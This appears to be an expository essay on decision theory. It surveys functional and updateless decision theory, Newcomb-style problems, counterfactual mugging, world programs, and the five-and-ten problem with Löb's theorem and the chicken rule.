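EDT and CDT agents would both accept an offer, made before the forecast, to bind themselves to the second rule. An updateless agent follows that rule without having bound itself, because it compares the two expectations above instead of the two sums in front of it. To do so, it must choose a rule instead of a single act, and it must not condition on seeing the million. If it chose a rule but still conditioned on what it saw, the forecast would be settled, and the best rule would again be one that takes both boxes.

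Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that sees a full box. It uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, namely its function's output for the input "full", rather than to update its beliefs before choosing. It then reasons that if the function returned "take both" for this input, the box it now sees as full would probably have been empty, and its body would have been acting on the output for "empty" instead.

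Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments that this is right. The first is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act as if one had. The second is based on the view, usual among economists, that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off. An EDT agent violates this principle. It does well if the boxes are opaque, with an expected $990,000, and badly if they are transparent, so it would pay for a blindfold. The third argument, to which Yudkowsky and Soares give the most weight, is that FDT agents leave with more money.

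Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the case to one of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. According to both CDT and EDT, she should not pay, and a traveller who knows she will act on this can't honestly promise to, so the driver leaves her. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million, yet many people who would take both boxes think that the traveller should pay. They conclude that intuitions about such cases are too sensitive to wording to decide the matter. People may also be responding to the traveller's debt of gratitude to the driver, which has no counterpart in the case of the boxes.

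The argument from money has less force in a case from *A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill 2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill her, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that she would go right. If it had forecast left, both boxes would have been safe. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining all this. FDT recommends taking the left box. A policy of going left despite the note kills her once in a trillion trillion cases and saves $100 in nearly all the others, so it has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill objects that FDT recommends an act certain to turn out worse than an available alternative, for the sake of situations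 she knows are not hers.

A defender can reply that an agent with this rule will almost certainly never face such a bomb, and that MacAskill judges the rule by its one failure. MacAskill can accept that it may be good to be the sort of agent who follows FDT and still deny that this makes each of the agent's acts rational. They disagree about what decision theory should evaluate, and neither the bomb case nor the transparent-box case seems to settle that.

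### Which processes compute the same function?

FDT has another difficulty, even for people who accept leaving the money in the box. It needs a graph that shows what would change if the agent's function had a different output, and nobody knows how to construct one in general. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

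If a function returns "cooperate" for some input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Supposing that it returns "defect" is a *logical counterfactual*, and the method of nearest possible worlds can't handle it because there is no possible world in which it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent can't avoid this problem by asking what would happen if it used some other function, because the predictor has modelled its actual function. To keep the forecast in line with the new act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if the actual function behaved like the other one, which is again to suppose something impossible.

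Two physical agents are never alike in every respect, so something must also determine whether they are alike in the respect that matters. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, so cooperating is better if the probability that the twin's act would match the agent's, whatever the agent's output, is above 0.5005. Now suppose two strangers from the same town make the same choice in 90% of such games because they had similar upbringings. They could be computing the same function, in which case the probability that one's act would match the other's, whatever the other's output, may be about 0.9 and they should cooperate. But the same 90% rate could be observed if they were alike only as two pink calculators are, in which case they should ignore the similarity and defect.

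MacAskill argues that often there is no fact about which of these is right. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign machine computes the negative of every answer ours gives, but if it means the opposite, the two machines compute the same thing in different notations. Which description is correct depends on how people read the display, so the physical processes don't settle it. The example is relevant because calculators are the standard illustration of subjunctive dependence. The problem matters less for the twins, who start from the same code and whose acts have the same payoffs, than for a predictor whose method only loosely resembles the agent's reasoning.

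Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the account is wrong. In one of his cases, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and followers of FDT in this situation lead worse lives than followers of CDT. This turns the argument from money against the theory. FDT's advice also depends on the graph, since it changes if the father's decision, made a generation earlier by a different man, was not a run of the same function.

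Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. People can also often tell when someone is predicting them and take that into account. CDT also requires the agent to start with a graph, but there is an established way to discover causal graphs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an experimenter could in principle find out what CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules. This method doesn't work for FDT, because no one can randomly assign a function's output for a given input. A function with a different output is a different function. They conclude that we can't yet say, even in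 principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

Their suggestion is to do without logical links and use updateless EDT, which scores a rule by E(U | R = r). An agent can estimate this by observing which rules go with which results, and the verdicts match FDT's in all three problems in the table. They also match in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against ordinary EDT. A householder has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds:

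- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is proof that there are no termites. But the letter doesn't affect whether there are termites. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If the agent's rule is to pay, the letter comes only if the house is sound, and the expected cost is 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). If its rule is to refuse, the letter comes only if there are termites, and the expected cost is 1,000,000t. An agent that conditions on its rule rather than on the letter refuses to pay, as CDT and FDT agents do.

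MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider badly specified. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend abandoning that problem. But updateless EDT has a drawback that isn't in the table. An agent that knows its own rule gives every other rule a probability of zero, so it can't condition on them, just as an agent using ordinary EDT can't condition on acts it knows it won't take. FDT avoids these undefined conditional probabilities by intervening, but it needs the missing graph to do so.

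Barnett's thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that the theories disagree about what an agent may hold fixed while it compares acts. Barnett sides with CDT, preferring to keep the physical links, and proposes a version of it that chooses policies. Like updateless CDT, this version does not condition on some of the agent's observations. Barnett considers this a virtue when the agent needs to give others a reliable assurance, as the traveller in the desert does.

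### An early decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reaches one-boxing without logical links or a choice between rules. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the standard reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find this reply "self-pitying". He separates the act from the *decision situation* that produces it, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention that results from them. Most decision graphs merge the two. A graph with a node for each is a *reflexive decision graph*.

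Spohn explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight, and that your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, you should decide to drink, and having decided includes not reopening the question at noon.

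In Newcomb's problem, Spohn draws one arrow from the decision situation to the act and another to the forecast. The agent chooses at that earlier node. Deciding on one box makes it likely that the predictor fills the opaque box, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Every arrow is causal and runs forwards in time. If we delete the node for the decision situation, we have to represent the remaining connection with an arrow from the act to the earlier forecast. Spohn says that this arrow reflects only a common cause, not backwards causation.

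Eells had drawn a similar graph and recommended taking both boxes. In his version, some unknown factor causes both the forecast and the agent's decision situation. The agent knows its decision situation, so it learns nothing more about the factor from its act, as in the tickle defence. Spohn's graph differs only in that the decision situation itself is a cause of the forecast. This fits the finding in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) that the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing assume different graphs relating the choice and the forecast. The paper adds that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, and that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

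The proposal also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, Spohn says someone with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer in some way other than through smoking, a rational person should not have the desire and so should not smoke. The second verdict assumes that people can give up a desire because it is harmful, which is more doubtful than the assumption that they can make a decision early.

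The main difficulty is that an agent may first hear of Newcomb's problem when it is already standing in front of the boxes, so it had no chance to decide before the forecast. Spohn answers that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. His answer is easier to accept for a computer program, whose response follows from code that existed before anyone described the boxes to it. But the earlier cause is then the program's decision rule, which brings the proposal close to updateless CDT.

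It also seems to share that theory's limitation. An early decision can cause a predictor's forecast because the predictor observes the agent, but the twin in the other room does not observe the agent. The two decisions have the same origins, but the agent's does not cause hers. So if the agent intervenes on its own decision situation in a graph with only physical arrows, the twin's choice stays the same and defecting still pays $1,000 more.

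## The world as a program that calls the agent

Someone has to draw the arrows in an FDT agent's graph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) had already proposed using a computer program instead of a graph. Dai built his theory from ideas under discussion on the forum LessWrong, before Yudkowsky had published his own. A program can *call* a procedure many times, each time giving it an input and continuing with whatever it returns. A *world program* computes how events unfold and calls the agent's decision procedure wherever that procedure matters. If the agent has a twin, the world program calls the same procedure twice.

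The agent is a procedure, S. Its input X contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. It considers what would follow if S returned Y on this input instead of something else. Most immediately, every program that calls S with X would receive Y and continue running. But a program might call another procedure that always gives the same output as S, or one that always returns the first bit of S's output. The agent's choice also determines what those procedures return, and Dai calls such effects *logical consequences*.

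The agent doesn't know which program describes its world, so in the simplest version it gives each one a weight, which works like a prior probability. It then scores each output by

EU(Y) = Σ wᵢ × P_Y(eᵢ) × U(eᵢ),

where the sum runs over the world programs and the ways each might run, wᵢ is the weight of a program, eᵢ is one possible history of its run, and P_Y(eᵢ) is the probability of that history on the supposition that S returns Y. The agent needs probabilities even if a program involves no chance, because it may be unable to work out what the program does. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies them, and says that how it would do so is an open problem. The small Y attached to P is therefore as contentious here as the small a in P_a(o).

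The agent never updates the weights on what it observes, so the theory became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines it as choosing the mapping from observations to acts that is best according to the agent's prior beliefs.

### Counterfactual mugging

An honest and accurate predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money. A world program for this case, adapted from Dai's, is:

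```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads:
        if S("heads") is "pay", subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is tails:
        if predict(S, "heads") is "pay", add 10,000 to balance
    return balance
```

The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and takes the $100 if S returns "pay". If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure instead of calling S. This procedure examines S to work out what it would return on the input "heads", and adds the prize if the answer is "pay". The last line reports the balance. The agent wants the average balance over the two coin results to be as large as possible.

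Suppose the prediction is perfect. If S returns "pay", the agent ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way. So the agent pays. If Omega is less reliable, the agent should still pay as long as returning "pay" raises the probability that Omega predicts "pay" by more than one percentage point.

EDT and CDT agents both refuse, because they know the coin landed heads and paying brings them nothing. Yet both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. LessWrong calls this *dynamic inconsistency* and considers it the main problem UDT solves. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent. A CDT agent would commit to paying before the scan, since this would change what the scan shows, but would refuse after the scan even if the coin were still in the air. An EDT agent would commit at any time until it learned how the coin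 landed, provided it regards its choice as evidence about the scan.

The same reasoning can favour refusing to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can release a virus that will cost both him and a share-trading program $150 million unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and a perfect predictor, so he will release it only if he foresees that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An updateless agent compares policies instead. Paying costs it $100 million, while refusing costs nothing because the researcher never releases the virus.

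Someone who objected to leaving $1,000 in plain view will also object to paying Omega after a toss the agent knows it lost. The world program doesn't answer this objection, because it only shows what the agent gains on average.

### Loops and repeated calls

Dai shows that an agent that never updates can still behave as if it learns. An urn contains five red and five white balls. The world program draws them one at a time without replacement, and at each draw calls S with the list of colours so far. S returns a probability that the next ball is red, and the program adds to its score the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn.

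Suppose the first ball is red. An ordinary agent would update its beliefs and answer 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The updateless agent still considers every order of the balls, but its answer to the input "red" affects its score only in the runs that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those runs, so 4/9 is the answer with the best average score. In counterfactual mugging, the answer to "heads" also affects the run in which the coin lands tails, which is why the two agents choose differently.

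The urn program calls S ten times in a single loop. A causal graph of the same game would need a separate node for each draw and each prediction. Drawing that graph is tedious but possible with ten balls. If the game instead continued until the agent made a bad enough prediction, the number of calls would depend on the agent's answers, so nobody could list the nodes in advance.

Programs also allow recursion, in which a procedure calls itself or calls another that calls it back. For example, a predictor might simulate an agent that is simulating the predictor. A causal graph would need arrows in both directions between the forecast and the choice, which the ban on cycles rules out. A program can include this mutual simulation, but it may then run forever. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids the regress with a hypothetical device that answers questions, sometimes randomly, about programs that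 themselves consult the device.

The most important difference for decision theory is that whoever draws a graph has to include an arrow linking the agent's choice and the forecast, while a world program need not contain that link explicitly. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is supposed to discover the link by studying the code of Omega's prediction procedure.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

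Dai's original agent chooses an output only for the input it has received, which can go wrong if the best answer to one input depends on its answer to another. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that treats the two choices as independent will choose $10 if it thinks the other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be $10. It would reason the same way if the coin had landed on the other side, so its belief that the other choice is probably $10 turns out to be correct.

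Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, first chooses a complete policy and then follows it for the input received. The best policy is to choose $20 on both sides. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it in 2017 lacks this revision.

Choosing a complete policy takes an enormous amount of computation. *UDT1.01*, the first part of a blog series on the theory, estimates the number of policies. With A possible acts, O possible observations at each step and n steps, the agent might face roughly Oⁿ histories, so there are roughly A^(Oⁿ) policies. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, the agent has to assign an act to each of 1,023 histories, which it can do in 2¹⁰²³ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸. No shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards only that policy and punishes any departure from it.

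Environments of this kind are just as unwieldy to describe, because the probability of the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy and its history. *UDT1.01* objects that updateless agents' prior beliefs contain a vast amount of information about the environment, and that nobody has explained where it comes from. The suggested remedy is to restrict the theory to environments with enough structure for an agent to learn.

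### One line of code between the theories

If we ignore the cost, the theory takes a very simple form. Let Env be a program that takes a policy as its input, runs the world with that policy and returns the resulting utility. The agent then needs only

arg max Env(Policy),

where the search runs over all policies. This formula contains no do-operator and no special node for the decision function. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Env could be:

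```
Env(Policy):
    forecast = Policy()
    opaque_box = 1,000,000 if forecast is "one box", else 0
    choice = Policy()
    if choice is "one box", return opaque_box
    otherwise return opaque_box + 1,000
```

The predictor runs the agent's policy, so the program calls Policy twice. It returns 1,000,000 for a policy of taking one box and 1,000 for a policy of taking both, so the search picks the first. The program for the twin prisoner's dilemma also calls Policy twice, once for the agent and once for the twin.

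A CDT agent in effect inserts another line after the second call:

```
    choice = override
```

The override replaces the agent's choice after the predictor has filled the boxes, so it doesn't change the forecast. Whatever the policy is, overriding with "both boxes" therefore brings $1,000 more than overriding with "one box". *Reflective Oracles* explains CDT in much the same way. A robot in a simulated world would evaluate its two options by simulating what would happen if something replaced the output signal of its decision-making component with 0 or with 1.

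A random hardware fault could have the same effect as this line. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's code, sees that it leads to one-boxing, and fills the box. At the moment of decision, a cosmic ray flips a bit in the agent's hardware and makes it take both boxes. If the predictor could not foresee the ray, the agent leaves with $1,001,000. Two-boxing would be correct if an agent could change its choice this way undetectably and at will, but one-boxing is correct if only the policy can vary and the predictor can read it. This suggests that CDT and FDT disagree about the environment and could both accept the same principle of rational choice.

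### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford reach a similar diagnosis using only probability theory. They imagine two players, Fearful and Realist. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's guess. Their joint probability factorises in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y) = P(y | g) × P(g).

Fearful and Realist each give the correct answer for the game they assume. Fearful assumes that the predictor sets P(g | y), and so determines how well its guesses match the choices, while the player sets P(y). In that game, the player should take one box. Realist assumes that the predictor sets P(g) and the player sets P(y | g), which has to be the same for both guesses because the player can't see which one the predictor made. In that game, the player should take both boxes.

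Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a player takes both boxes three-quarters of the time, whatever the predictor guesses. The predictor then guesses "one box" equally often whether the player takes one box or both. But a predictor that is 99% accurate about each choice must guess "one box" 99% of the time when the player takes one and 1% of the time when the player takes both. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless the player always makes the same choice, which leaves nothing to compare. Wolpert and Benford therefore consider the exact accuracy irrelevant, and they conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies the game.

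Realist's assumption looks much stronger if the predictor guesses after the choice, perhaps after watching the player. Realist must then believe that the player can hide the choice so completely that the predictor can only guess at random. A later forum post, *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, builds on this analysis and argues that people who disagree about which boxes to take really disagree about what Omega is.

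That may be true of some two-boxers, but not of all of them. Stalnaker, who advised two-boxers to bet on not getting the million, didn't think they could hide from the predictor. A CDT agent doesn't expect a cosmic ray to strike it, either. It imagines the override to compare its options, much as Lewis imagines a small miracle without believing that one will happen. An agent that runs Env with a policy other than its own is also imagining something that will not happen, since the predictor has examined the policy it actually has. The two agents can therefore agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about rational choice, because they differ on which change to the program shows what their options are worth.

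With only the guess and the choice as variables, Wolpert and Benford's two factorisations also can't represent something that produces both, such as Spohn's decision situation or the procedure that a world program calls twice.

### Finding the calls

The main difficulty in applying the formula arg max Env(Policy) to Newcomb's problem is writing Env. The line "forecast = Policy()" makes the forecast vary with the policy. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, considers a predictor that runs a different program, agent2, which gives the same output as the agent's own program but need not resemble it in any other way. If we write "forecast = agent2()" in the program above, changing Policy no longer changes the forecast. Two-boxing then scores $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the search selects it. But agent2 has also returned "both boxes", so the agent leaves with only $1,000. The predictor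 is as accurate as before, but the search gives the opposite answer because one line of Env names a different program.

Nesov therefore recommends leaving the calls unmarked. His world program has no inputs, so its code completely determines its result. The agent has to work out for itself how that result depends on its decision. For example, it might prove that the world program returns 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both, and one-box for that reason. The proof can use the fact that agent2 matches the agent, whatever names appear in the code. (An agent that can prove things about its own output faces a further difficulty, known as the five-and-ten problem.)

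Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* discusses the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, raised a more general objection. Dai had written a world program in which the predictor and the agent both use S. Drescher wrote another in which the predictor uses a separate constant, S1, which is in fact the same procedure. The two programs give the same payout for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in the payout they would give if S returned something else, which a decision theory is supposed to determine. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one but thought the theory might beg the question by starting from it.

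Dai replied to Drescher that a real AI would consider all possible world programs instead of receiving one convenient program. It would work out which ones it might be in by checking which of them call it with the inputs it has received. This explains how the agent could choose among programs, but the agent would still have to recognise a call to S. That is hard with Drescher's S1 and with any predictor that uses only an approximate model of the agent.

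In the physical world, no labels mark where the agent is called. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer would mention transistors, and the agent's action would arise from a great many of them. It may be hard to draw a boundary around that action if the agent has spread itself across several machines. An agent also affects its surroundings in ways other than through its output. If some decisions take more computation than others and the hardware can overheat, the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its answer as well as on the answer itself. Soares and Fallenstein raise these points against causal graphs with a single node for the action, but the same points apply equally to a program with a single call. Env could in principle account for the heat, because its input is a whole program rather than just a list of answers, but whoever writes Env would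 still have to find out which parts of the machine are running that program.

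## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

Nesov's agent is supposed to work out what its acts lead to by proving theorems about a world program in which the calls to the agent are unmarked. This can fail even in a decision with no predictor, no twin and no uncertainty. Suppose the agent cares only about money and can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, so it should take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant use this *five-and-ten problem* to show how proofs can lead an agent that knows its own source code to take the 5.

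### Two short programs

The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that returns the agent's winnings:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    search for proofs of statements of the form
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y",
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
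```

Each program has access to its own source code and the other's. A standard technique called quining lets a program refer to its own code. A proof here is a derivation in a formal system such as *Peano arithmetic*, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. "Implies" has its meaning in logic, so "p implies q" is false only if p is true and q is false.

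If A searches for long enough, it returns 5, even though anyone who reads U can see that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10. From those payoffs, one would expect the search to find the statement with x = 5 and y = 10 and none with x > y, so that A would return 10.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is

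□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" (□P → P), then it can prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. For example, if a system proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Now let P be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

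1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then A's search finds a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because "A() = 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can reproduce it and prove □P → P.
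5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent turns down the 10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent turns down the 10. The proof contains no mistake, so the agent can't correct its choice by thinking longer.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 only by default. An agent that treated the two bills the same way would look for any proof of what each one pays and take the better one. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10, because the proof that comes from reading U is very short.

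Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains how that protection can fail. Suppose U carries out a long computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof has to follow the computation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, since it relies only on the agent never reaching that part of the program, so it may be shorter. If the long computation instead ended in a payment of 0, the agent might take the correct bill for a spurious reason.

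Slepnev's main example is an agent that accepts proofs from another program. The agent checks each proof, and if a valid one shows that some act is best, it performs that act. Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to construct a program whose valid proof makes the agent take 5 when it could have had 10. An agent can therefore choose badly even when every proof it receives is valid.

### Every payoff or none

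Once A returns 5, the statement "A() = 10 implies U() = u" is true for every u. It is true for 10, the value we want the agent to use, but also for 0 and for a million. True implications therefore determine the payoff only of the act the agent takes, so they don't single out one function from acts to outcomes. This defeats the plain form of Nesov's approach, in which the agent uses whatever implications it can prove to learn how the world depends on its decision.

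Conditional probability has the opposite defect. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, every probability conditional on taking the 10 is 0/0, so conditioning leaves the payoff of taking the 10 undefined. An ideal Bayesian agent can't avoid this problem, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth and so knows what it will do as soon as it knows its own code. Demski and Garrabrant add that less powerful reasoners can have the same problem.

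We avoid this trouble when we read the two programs, because we can imagine replacing A with a program that takes the 10 and seeing what U returns. An agent could do the same by proving what U returns for each possible policy. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, notes that this gives correct answers if the world depends only on which act the agent performs. But he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, as an agent must when the predictor runs agent2 instead of the agent's own program.

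People can take the 10 even when they know in advance that they will. They may be able to imagine taking the 5 only through an absurd story, such as having gone blind, but the 5 still looks worse, so the absurdity does no harm. The formal agent's absurd story is about taking the 10, and it stops the agent from ever doing so. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody yet understands how a reasoner should work out the consequences of acts it won't perform, even when it knows everything else about its situation. They are not predicting that advanced machines will take the 5.

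### Playing chicken with the universe

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can reason from false premises and still choose well. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of "A() = a implies U() = u", and then takes the action with the highest u it has found. Like Nesov's agent, it proves what each choice pays and takes one box, so the premise of its implication about taking both boxes is false.

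The payoff the agent expects for one-boxing must be correct, because one-boxing makes the premise true. The agent also cannot derive a contradiction from supposing that it takes both boxes. If it could, it could also prove that taking both pays a billion dollars. It would then take both and receive $1,000, and its formal system would have proved something false. As Nesov puts it, the consequences of the acts the agent rejects *appear* consistent to it, although they are not.

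This guarantee covers only the act the agent chooses. In a comment on Slepnev's post, a reader describes a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. Suppose some source gives the agent probabilities for logical statements, with 99% for both "act 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "act 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent performs act 2, and both implications are true. Dai's updateless agent gets its probabilities from a mathematical intuition subroutine, and this example shows that such a subroutine could assign high probability only to true statements and still lead the agent to choose the worse act.

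Nesov suggested a remedy, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before looking for any payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will *not* perform a particular act. If it can, it performs that act immediately. This is known as *playing chicken with the universe*, or the *chicken rule*.

Suppose an agent compares the provable payoffs of the two bills and also follows the chicken rule. If "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" were provable, the system could also prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" from the code of U. Since U can't return both 0 and 10, the system could then prove that A() is not 10. The chicken rule would make the agent take the 10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, then, no spurious proof about the 10 exists. The same reasoning applies to the 5. The agent finds only the payoffs 5 and 10, and takes the 10.

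The rule gives the right answer here, but Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with it because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also difficult to extend to probabilities. The natural version is to perform any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this might only raise the act's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

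An agent can also learn what it will do without a mathematical proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number on the bill just before it chooses, and at no other time, so a brain scan can reveal what it is about to do. If the agent treated the scan as proof, the rule would require it to do the opposite, and the scan would no longer be reliable.

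A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* points out that the chicken rule fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if the chicken rule forced it to, which would mean it had proved it wouldn't cross. Its logic would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore doesn't cross, even though crossing would have been safe.

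### Knowing the order of the search

The spurious proof depends on a step from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it and act on it". Benson-Tilsen observes that an even-handed agent can't always take this step. If it could, it could also prove that it takes the 10, and its system would be inconsistent. To take the step, the agent must know a lot about its search order, for example that if a proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" exists, it will find that proof before any that gives the 10 a different payoff.

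He works out what happens to an agent that does know the order. For each act, the agent checks the possible payoffs one by one and records the first that the act provably implies. It checks them with a *halting oracle*, which in this model is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given statement is provable. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff. If the agent can prove that it won't perform an act, that act provably implies every payoff, so the agent records the first one it checks. The recorded payoff is therefore always either the true one or the first one on the list.

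Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it tries for each act. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the 10 if there is a tie. The theorem then implies that the agent takes the 5 if it first tries a payoff of 0 for taking the 10 and a payoff above 0 for taking the 5. In the other seven of the nine combinations of first payoffs, it takes the 10.

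A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can't tell in advance which search orders are harmful. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only strategy that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible payoff first for every act (or infinity, if there is no highest). If the agent could prove that it wouldn't perform some act, it would record the top payoff for that act and then perform an act it had proved it wouldn't perform, so a sound system contains no such proof. The strategy is another form of the chicken rule. He takes the result as "some small evidence" that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs has to limit its self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

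### Hardware faults and experiments

A real machine might know its code perfectly but can't be certain its hardware will run the code correctly. That uncertainty gives every act a probability above zero, so 0/0 no longer arises. Demski and Garrabrant don't think this solves the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between 5 and 10 dollars can often still apply the same spurious reasoning to the case where it does.

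The probabilities may also be well defined but useless for choosing. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably fail in many other ways, so the expected outcome, given that the agent goes right, is very bad. An agent that always goes left for this reason alone has made a mistake, because an undamaged agent might do well on the right.

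The damage is a confounder, so an agent with a causal graph could avoid the mistake by intervening on its act, but it would first need the graph.

Another remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent performs a random act with some small probability ε. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the 10, receive 10 dollars and correct its expectations. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent should take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is like the chicken rule with a lower threshold.

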